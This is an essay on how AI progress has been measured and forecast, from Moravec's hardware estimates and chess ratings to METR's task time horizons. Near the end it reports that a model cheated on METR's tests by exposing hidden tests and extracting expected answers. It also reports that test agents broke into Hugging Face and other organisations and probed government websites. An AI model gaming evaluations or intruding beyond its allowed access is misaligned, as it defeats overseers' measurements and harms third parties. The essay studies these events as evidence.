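In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976), then a student at Stanford, used the falling price of hardware to estimate when a computer could match a person. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, and concluded that it was about a million times as powerful as the laboratory's PDP-10. The price per electronic function had fallen tenfold every five years, from $100 for a transistor in 1951 to a twentieth of a cent in 1976. He expected microprocessors to speed up the fall, so that by about 1986 a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers, enough to match a person.

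In his 1998 paper Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function and robot vision programs did something similar. The calculation has four steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
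3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS.
4. If the price trend continues, a $1,000 computer will reach that speed in the 2020s.

The date depends on the doubling time. Moravec put the power available to individual AI programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS, between 17 and 18 doublings short of 100 million MIPS. If power doubles every 12 months, it reaches that level in about 2016. If it doubles every 18 months, it gets there in 2024, and if every two years, in 2033. A machine with 500 MIPS probably cost more than $1,000 in 1998, so a $1,000 machine would get there a few years later.

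Because the trend is exponential, an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by fewer than seven doublings, or only about ten years at 18 months each. Sandberg considered the retina a very uncertain guide to the rest of the brain. His own rough estimate, based on the connections between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, which would delay the date by about ten years.

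Sandberg also argued from the number of neurons that 100 million MIPS was too low, but his figures imply that it was too high. He gave the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Moravec preferred volume to neuron count because evolution could as easily use two small neurons as one twice the size.

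Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess computing was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support for his estimate. This is weak evidence, because nobody had measured that fraction and Moravec could have called a third plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much power.

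Moravec's dates slipped over the years, as Simon's had. In his 2004 account, his estimate of the brain's computing power rises from a trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 10 trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s, while the expected date moves from the mid-1980s to about 2030. Most of the delay came from assuming a smaller budget. In 1974 he had imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, costing a few billion dollars, whereas by 1998 he was waiting for a $1,000 computer. With prices falling tenfold every five years, a brain estimate 100 times larger adds ten years and a budget a million times smaller adds thirty, which together move the date from 1984 to 2024. The price trend had held up well, but he had misjudged how much anyone would pay.

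### From computing power to intelligence

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, rejected the idea that computing power was what the field lacked. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he thought existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times as much power. He also thought existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. Moravec later recalled him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

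McCarthy supported this with a calculation from Moravec's own figures. A PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to process one picture fully. If vision required only computing power, a patient researcher should already have been able to demonstrate it slowly. McCarthy called it "simply false" that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known.

The best answer to McCarthy is that computing power also helps people find the right program. Moravec had argued that faster machines would let researchers compare schemes by experiment. Someone who waits two days for each picture can test fewer than 200 ideas a year. On this view, more computing power makes the discovery more likely and quicker, but does not guarantee it.

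By 1998 Moravec had some evidence linking progress in AI to computing power. General computing power had grown a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program had stayed at about 1 MIPS, because laboratories bought cheaper machines for more people. The power available to AI programs then doubled roughly every year, and over the same period robots began to drive long distances and programs began to recognise print and speech. For vision programs, roughly 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 to track a patch of grey and 100 to follow a road.

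Simon predicted that by 1967 a computer would be chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Both happened about thirty years late. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec's freeze lasted about as long as these delays, but it cannot explain the delay in chess, because chess programs were Moravec's main exception. Computer companies kept lending them their largest machines for the publicity.

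Hanson, an economist, objected that Moravec had drawn his examples from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many researchers avoided these fields because they thought computing power was the obstacle there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and progress on those problems need not follow the hardware trend. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous computing power, but he still thought that computing power determined the rate of progress at the time.

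Hanson had found a selection problem, because a correlation in fields where everyone expected speed to matter is poor evidence about common sense or conversation. McCarthy's position also had a weakness, because he gave no way to tell how close the missing ideas were.

Later data showed that hardware accounted for only part of the progress, even where progress was easy to measure. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected evidence on how much better methods had improved results, apart from faster machines. The gains from methods were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so a graph of hardware alone would have missed between a third and a half of the total improvement, measured in doublings. Progress was fairly smooth from year to year, although the data were often noisy.

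The six domains were hardly a representative sample of intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, lists them as logic solvers, chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming (a type of planning problem), and some machine learning. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that mixed integer programming attracted attention because it had improved so much. Selecting a series because it has risen makes overall progress look faster than it was.

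### Two warnings that used the hardware trend

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the best-known warning based on hardware. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called hardware progress "an amazingly steady curve" and based his forecast "largely on this trend". A magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), omitted the word "largely".

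Vinge's forecast is a serious counterexample to the claim that nobody had a series. He had a long, public record of a rising quantity, a reason to think it mattered and a range of dates. He also described what would count against him, which gave readers something to watch for besides the final date. If the brain was far more powerful than most researchers believed, he expected the hardware curves to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work.

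But Vinge's evidence covered only hardware, and he knew it. He described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, while another minority thought they might be short by a factor of 10 billion. At 18 months per doubling, those gaps would take 15 and 50 years to close. He also expected the software to involve "lots of false starts" and arrive only after the hardware had overtaken the brain. He had arguments but no measurements for the danger itself. He thought competition would make a ban ineffective and people could not confine a machine that reasoned a million times faster than they did.

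*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) shows more directly how the trend could change someone's mind. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had helped design three microprocessors and had known about Moore's law for decades without alarm. Until 1999 he thought the trend might stop around 2010. Then a physicist told him that electronics built from single molecules had become practical, and he came to believe that it could run for another 30 years.

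If computing power kept doubling every 18 months from 2000 to 2010, computers would become about 100 times as powerful. If the trend continued to 2030, they would become a million times as powerful, which Joy thought enough for human-level computing power. He wrote that he might be creating tools for "the technology that may replace our species". His view of what caused the trend had changed, although the data for past years had not. Popper would have approved of Joy's wanting a reason to expect the trend to continue.

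Even experts find such reasons hard to judge. Moravec describes how engineers in the mid-1970s argued in detail that chips with features 3 micrometres wide were close to the limit. By 1996 the features were approaching 0.1 micrometres, and similar articles were appearing.

Joy's alarm began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that intelligent robots were coming soon. He worried at least as much about engineered germs and self-copying microscopic machines. Like Vinge, he used the hardware trend to argue that intelligent machines were near, but to argue that they would be dangerous he relied on other evidence, including his own experience of how often complicated software fails.

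### Chess ratings

Chess offered what Turing's imitation game had lacked, a scale that covered weak players as well as strong ones. In the Elo system, a player's rating goes up or down according to results against opponents of known rating. If one player is rated d points above another, the expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 Elo points gives an expected score of 76%. Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, quotes a rule of thumb of 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. Kasparov's rating passed 2800 in 1997, the year he lost a match to the computer Deep Blue. Bernstein's program of the late 1950s played "atrociously", in Moravec's word, so chess programs climbed nearly the whole human range in about forty years.

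That is roughly 2,000 points, or 50 a year. Over the same forty years, the number of move sequences the machines could examine grew ten-million-fold, or about 23 doublings. Each doubling came with about 85 points on average, although better programs account for part of the gain. Ratings kept rising past the human limit, and the best program on a Swedish list of chess computers was rated 3558 in July 2020.

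Such a list is hard to calibrate. Ratings depend only on results between players, so if computers play mainly against each other, the gaps between their ratings can be accurate while the whole scale drifts away from the human one. Regular games against people would correct the drift, much as Scripps checked its reference gases against the manometer, but this stops working once people lose nearly every game.

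The public paid more attention to Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov than to the ratings. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½. That is 58% of the points, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points if we treat the six games as a random sample. The result shows that the two were close, but it doesn't establish which was stronger. The public attention resembled the reaction to carbon dioxide reaching 400 ppm in 2013.

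### When a solved task stops counting

Many computer scientists once thought chess was a good measure of intelligence. The long rise in computer chess ratings still did not serve as a warning about machines in general, partly because opinions about chess changed when the machines won.

Moravec noticed that Deep Blue's builders did not claim it was intelligent, while Kasparov, who played against it, reported "alien intelligence". He thought that people who can see the mechanical steps never feel they are looking at a mind. Similarly, the public had called early computers "giant brains" for their arithmetic, but stopped taking the name seriously after seeing how stupid the machines were at everything else. The checkers program Chinook had been beating the world's best human players since 1994, and few people noticed.

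It was reasonable to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence after Deep Blue won, although sceptics may sometimes have raised the standard unfairly when a machine met it. People had believed that nobody could play excellent chess without general intelligence, which would have made a machine's victory alarming. But Deep Blue played excellent chess and could do nothing else, so its victory showed that the belief was wrong.

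The change still makes a warning harder to give. If people respond to each success by deciding that the task never required intelligence, no sequence of successes can convince them. Forecasters and their listeners would have to agree beforehand what a result would mean, as Callendar and his critics could do with carbon dioxide. Gruenberger's 1962 task list could have served this purpose if people had also agreed how much each task should count.

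### Speech recognition and the common-task method

Speech recognition had the closest thing to a monitoring programme for machine ability. From the late 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military, paid rival laboratories to work on the same recordings, and the National Bureau of Standards ran the tests. Researchers call this arrangement the common-task method. The bureau, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 1988, had once shared the cost of the Mauna Loa observatory.

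In the speech recognition tests, every laboratory received the same recordings and transcripts for developing its system. The testers held back other recordings, then released them to all the laboratories at once and scored the systems' transcripts by the same rules. The main score was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A system that gets six words wrong, misses three and adds one in a passage of 100 words has an error rate of 10%.

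These rules removed several problems that had troubled Wiener and Simon. The laboratories could not choose flattering examples, outsiders did the scoring, and bad results counted along with good ones. With 10,000 test words and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because errors cluster, for instance when one speaker has an unfamiliar accent, but a test of that size can still detect modest progress.

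Moravec describes Sphinx II, a 1992 Carnegie Mellon system that could recognize several thousand words spoken by arbitrary English speakers. It had learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. But *performance trends in ai* (2017) judged that speech recognition systems were still far from human accuracy, and that their accuracy was improving roughly linearly.

A common task also produces a useful series for only a short time. Once error rates were low, the sponsor moved to harder material, from questions with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words to newspaper text read aloud and then to telephone conversations. If a system had an error rate of 5% on the old material and 40% on the new, plotting both results on one line would wrongly suggest that its ability had collapsed. Running the same systems on both sets would solve this, just as Scripps kept its nitrogen standards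 when it switched to air. But a sponsor that wants better speech recognition has little reason to keep paying for tests on a problem it considers solved.

The programme's purpose also limited its value as a warning. Managers used its tests to learn which methods worked, and nobody was responsible for asking whether machines were becoming dangerous. Even if someone had asked, a falling word error rate could only have supported a claim about transcription, or perhaps about eavesdropping, because a machine can transcribe a plan without being able to make one.

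### What an honest index would have shown before 2010

Suppose that in 1960 someone had listed a broad range of tasks, from arithmetic and chess to conversation and finding one's way around a kitchen. Each year they would have scored the best machine on each task, on a scale from beginner to expert, and published the scores with their average.

This index would probably have risen visibly. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* finds that programs took about four decades to pass through the human range in chess and about two in backgammon, and that machine translation also seemed to be moving through it gradually. An average over many tasks would be smoother still. People would have seen progress continue after 1973, when the field's reputation was poor, without having to trust a forecaster's dates.

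The index could also have stayed almost flat for a generation. The example here uses nine tasks that need 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 100 million MIPS. It assumes, following Moravec, that a machine can do each task as soon as it has enough computing power. The figures for AI programs and robots in his papers then give the following scores.

| Year | Computing power available | Tasks mastered, out of nine |
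|---|---|---|
| 1960 | about 1 MIPS | 1 |
| 1990 | about 1 MIPS | 1 |
| 1998 | 500 MIPS | 3 |
| 2004 | about 1,000 MIPS | 4 |

In 1990, this index would have shown thirty years without progress. That flat line could not favour either sceptics, who would have taken it as proof that thinking machines were far away, or Moravec, who expected them within decades. Both would have predicted it, Moravec because researchers were still using 1-MIPS machines.

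People would probably still have found the flat line reassuring. Moravec reports that many experienced AI researchers, looking back on fifty years in which computers had barely matched insects, found it more believable that machine intelligence was a few centuries away than a few decades. A slow rise could have had the same effect. If the index had gone from 5% to 15% between 1965 and 2010, a straight line would have reached 100% nearly four centuries after 2010. Even a reader who believed the forecast might not have worried. When Joy told the computer designer Danny Hillis that he was worried about people merging with robots, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

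The choice of scale would have mattered too. AI Impacts, summarising Grace's study, notes that several kinds of machine learning had made steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy up to 2013. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so an index of it can flatten while the machines are still improving quickly. A system that goes from 90% to 99% gains only nine points but makes a tenth as many mistakes.

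The weights could have led to the opposite mistake. Experts in 1960 would probably have given chess and theorem-proving a large share of the index, because they regarded both as high achievements of the mind. By 1997 the index would have been high, although no robot could tidy a room. Anyone who then lowered the weight of chess would have had a good reason, but would have seemed to be adjusting the index to suit a conclusion.

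An honest index of machine ability would probably have done little to alarm people before 2010, and it might have made them complacent. It would have been more useful alongside the price of computing. By 1990 the two together would have shown that ability had barely improved while general computing power had grown a hundred-thousandfold, with very little of that growth reaching AI programs. This would have supported a conditional warning that if a lack of computing power was holding the programs back, they should start to improve when researchers got more. Researchers did get more during the 1990s, so those few years would have tested the warning better than the previous thirty. But people would have needed scores from the flat years to notice any improvement.

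## Capability series from 2010 to 2026 compared with Mauna Loa

Researchers began keeping such scores every year in the 2010s. From 2010 to 2017, the ImageNet contest had each team's program sort the same photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per photograph. The winner's error rate fell from about 28% to about 2% over those years. Since 2017, Stanford University's AI Index has collected results from many such tests in a yearly report.

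At an error rate of 2%, ImageNet was close to saturation, the point at which a benchmark's scores are too high to distinguish between systems. Researchers then move to a harder benchmark whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so nobody can draw a long trend line, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Scores could also mislead before they saturated. By 2018 language models were beating people on one test of reading comprehension, but they were still useless for most tasks.

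One remedy is to combine many benchmarks, as the research group Epoch AI does in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the systems together. Systems that took both an old test and a new one connect the two scales, much as Scripps linked its old reference gases to its new ones. But the index has no natural unit, so a reader can't tell what ten more points would enable a machine to do. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fitting, and found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up. The computing power used to train leading systems has also grown steeply, but like Moravec's prices, it measures an input.

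### From success rates to hours

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI ability in a familiar unit, time. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file from four names, took people a few seconds, and the longest took up to 30 hours.

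Skilled programmers attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and h is the time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly that chance falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

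Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. For an 80% chance, the task has to be about 12 minutes long, which is 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

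The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. It doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt has likened the chart of these horizons to the Keeling curve and suggested that it could do for AI risk what the curve did for carbon dioxide. The paper adds that the chart shows a statistical estimate, whereas Keeling measured a physical quantity directly.

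The table applies the six conditions for a credible series to both.

| Condition | Mauna Loa record | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Molecules of carbon dioxide per million of dry air | Hours of skilled work, which depend on whose work METR times |
| Stable calibration | Reference gases checked against a manometer | A change of tasks altered the measured growth by about a quarter |
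| Independent repetition | A second programme at the same site since 1974 | Public data, but one organisation chose the tasks and ran the tests |
| Enough readings | A clear rise within a few years | A clear rise, at a rate uncertain by a factor of two |
| Independence from the warning | Keeling helped write the 1965 warning | METR came out of an AI safety group, and developers review some of its reports |
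| Separate evidence of harm | Physics of infrared absorption, then studies of climate and its effects | No comparable theory, but real incidents in 2026 |

### Whose hours

An hour of human work is a less definite unit than a part per million because people work at different speeds. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Using maintainers' times instead of contractors' would shorten a model's measured time horizon by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 28 months on the original trend. As with water vapour in Keeling's air samples, the choice distorts the slope only if it is made inconsistently.

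Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise of the chart flawed for this reason. Some spatial puzzles take a person seconds but defeat a machine that can quickly finish jobs that would take a person a week. Within METR's collection, the logarithm of human time accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rates. The relationship may not hold for other tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite later research that found only a weak one across a broad range of paid work.

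Nguyen and Fithian also found that, in METR's own data, tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. In the Mauna Loa record, by contrast, an increase of one part per million means the same at 315 as at 430.

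Their reanalysis still supports the trend. When they rescaled their estimates of the models' ability and plotted them without converting them into human time, the chart was almost identical to METR's. The rise in the scores is a real pattern, even if "hours" is sometimes the wrong name for what they measure.

### Changing the tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its collection with a larger one of 228 tasks. On the old tasks, the horizon had grown from 5.4 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. On the new tasks, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings in 29 months instead of 4.7. By comparison, correcting Keeling's reference gases changed a ten-year rise from 10 ppm to 10.8 ppm.

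METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It also changed its testing software at the same time, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software and found that the change made only a modest difference.

A company that keeps an old AI model can let others retest it decades later, an advantage Keeling lacked because nobody can sample the air of 1960 again. In practice, METR retested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

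A correction to METR's statistical method in March 2026 lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.3 hours in January and about 4.9 hours in the data file that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* used in October. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress, so it hardly affects the trend.

The choice of starting date matters far more. By METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. Models would reach that horizon in January 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, or in February 2028 if each took 196.

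Individual readings are also uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But this noise is less damaging because the trend is so steep. If the horizon doubles every four months, the whole interval covers about 15 months of progress. Keeling's yearly averages for 1959 to 1963 scattered by about 0.13 ppm, so a 95% interval for one of them covered eight or nine months of the rise in carbon dioxide.

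### Running out of long tasks

An infrared analyzer can measure 430 ppm of carbon dioxide as easily as 315, but METR can measure a model only if some of its tasks are too hard for that model. METR had 31 tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, and it had estimated rather than measured the human time for 26 of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. METR could therefore say only that Claude Mythos Preview, tested that spring, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

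Cheating then made the horizon harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. For example, the model exploited a bug to reveal hidden tests and extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such runs. Those two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider any of the estimates a reliable measure of the model's ability.

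Someone worried about danger might learn more from the cheating than from the time horizon, because the cheating is evidence about what the model does when a forbidden method is available, which a time horizon was never meant to measure.

METR published a new series in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) announced it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

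These additions make the measure more relevant and less like Keeling's. A program can mark code, but METR's own researchers had to decide whether a test design was useful, and others might have decided differently.

### Why developers can train for a benchmark

Visitors' cars disturbed the analyzer on Mauna Loa, but the visitors had nothing to gain from a higher reading. Nobody could change the background level of carbon dioxide without changing how much the whole world emitted or absorbed.

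A benchmark is a small sample of tasks that stands for a much larger set. Developers can train a model on similar tasks, and its score will then rise faster than its ability at everything else. They also have a motive to do so, because AI companies have competed to beat one another's time horizons, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express.

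The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* shows how easy this could be. HCAST supplied most of METR's tasks between one minute and 16 hours long, and a public appendix describes its tasks. Only 14 tasks in the original series were roughly 1.5 to 3.5 hours long, and most of the candidates in that range were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning work. A developer could buy or generate similar practice material. If practice raised a model's successes on those 14 tasks from 5 to 9, its success rate in that range would rise from 36% to 64%. On the curve with a slope of 0.6, that increase corresponds to two doublings of the horizon, though the effect would be smaller in METR's fit to all the tasks.

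Marcus notes that METR keeps most of its problems unpublished, which makes it harder for a model to memorise answers. Training on cybersecurity puzzles also makes a model better at breaking into computers, so a higher score is a fair warning of that danger, but it is misleading when people treat it as a measure of general ability.

### METR's critics

METR's staff have openly acknowledged the chart's weaknesses. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", as quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson. The staff mainly defend the chart by arguing that its slope is more reliable than any single point. If the tasks are easy for machines, every model's horizon is too long, but this shared error largely cancels in comparisons between models. For the same reason, Keeling's trend was reliable despite the error in his reference gases. Even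 if every horizon were ten times too long, the original trend would reach any given level only about 23 months later.

This defence fails if the error grows over time, as it would if developers trained harder for the test each year. The growing error would act like drift in a reference gas.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR had rated its longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Witkin points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. Kwa and colleagues had reported that models did worse on messier tasks but improved at a similar pace on both halves. Both observations can be right, since Witkin is criticising the level of METR's trend line, not its slope.

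*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a February 2026 preprint, made a more direct challenge by fitting METR's data with an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. FAI, an American technology think tank, replied that OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day that kept to the exponential trend. That counts against a plateau in early 2026 but can't exclude a later one, because the lower part of an S-curve looks exponential. Nobody can explain a doubling of the time horizon as well as burning fuel explains the rise in carbon dioxide, so Popper's objection to extending unexplained trends applies more strongly to the time horizon.

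Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with work inside AI companies. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task at which models succeed 80% of the time, is only about 9 minutes for real research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on METR's data give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied.

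OpenAI's published figures suggest that this dispute is partly about which success rate to use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives its agents' estimated success rates on tasks of two to four hours and of four to eight hours. The horizons in the table come from placing each rate at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing a curve like METR's through the two points for each month.

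| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 130 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this rough reading, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon rose by only 30%. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate the curve far below two hours, and the kinds of task people gave the agents may have changed. In METR's 2025 data the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, so agents may have a reliability problem in real work that METR's tidy tasks don't reveal.

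The relevant horizon depends on the harm. A company that wants to replace an employee needs an agent that rarely fails. An attacker who can recognise success may need only one success, and with a 46% chance per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. Real attempts are less independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

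### Who does the measuring

METR is only partly independent. Its founders came from another AI safety nonprofit, and it shares a building with other safety groups. Philanthropies pay for most of its work, but the AI companies give it computing credits. Some of its staff also issue their own warnings, as Keeling did in 1965.

AI developers have more influence over what METR can publish than any oil company had over the Mauna Loa measurements. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 for ten working days before its release, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. These arrangements don't show that either company changed a result. But METR needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and nobody needed a company's permission to sample the air.

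METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the raw data and analysis code, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian to test the method. Because they still relied on METR's tasks and runs, their test is a better check on the analysis than on the calibration. The same is true of the agreement between Mauna Loa and the South Pole, since both stations used Scripps's standards.

### Warnings that extend the line

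The time-horizon chart reached people who had no interest in AI risk. The Indian Express article describes Wall Street investors studying it closely, and repeats the half-serious claim that it was holding up the world's stock market. Unlike the Keeling curve, which never gave anyone a reason to invest in carbon dioxide, the chart encouraged companies to build more data centres even as it frightened safety researchers.

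It also let forecasters make predictions that others could check quickly. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave 24 hours as her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Three weeks later Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. She had a reason to revise within weeks, even if the new reading was noisy, while Simon's critics had to wait ten years to show that he was wrong about chess.

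According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Senator Bernie Sanders and others before the idea became front-page news in the summer of 2026.

The strongest warnings of late 2026 relied on a different series. On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Scores on the company's internal version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

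METR tried to measure how close machines had come to the "intelligence explosion" that I. J. Good described in 1965. Rodriguez uses METR's findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* to warn of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each AI helps build its successor sooner, leaving people less time to check that the new one is safe. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that "naive extrapolation" puts full self-improvement perhaps less than a year away, and thinks it would probably kill everyone.

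The index shows that scores rose faster, but to believe these warnings a reader must also accept METR's view of the cause, expect the feedback to continue and think that the result would be dangerous. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about the role of AI, including much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement about Anthropic largely on trust, whereas they could inspect the details of Keeling's stations.

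### Trend or incident

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026, and incidents explain the timing better than any trend line. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during faulty tests, and then paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models after agents probed US government websites.

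The Indian Express likewise describes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary worldwide slowdown as a response to the hacking incidents. OpenAI similarly reports, in an account of its staff's time, that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that the growth picked up significantly after the company began responding to the Hugging Face attack.

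In August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities, and it suspended internal work with Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. The decision required OpenAI to assess one model against a threshold, but not to forecast the abilities of later models.

The trend may still have affected how people interpreted the incidents. If AI had not been improving, the Hugging Face attack could have seemed like a serious but ordinary security failure. People who expected the next models to be much more capable had reason to treat it as an early example of something worse. Nobody can say how much of the reaction came from the trend and how much from the incidents, because the public learned of both in the same year.

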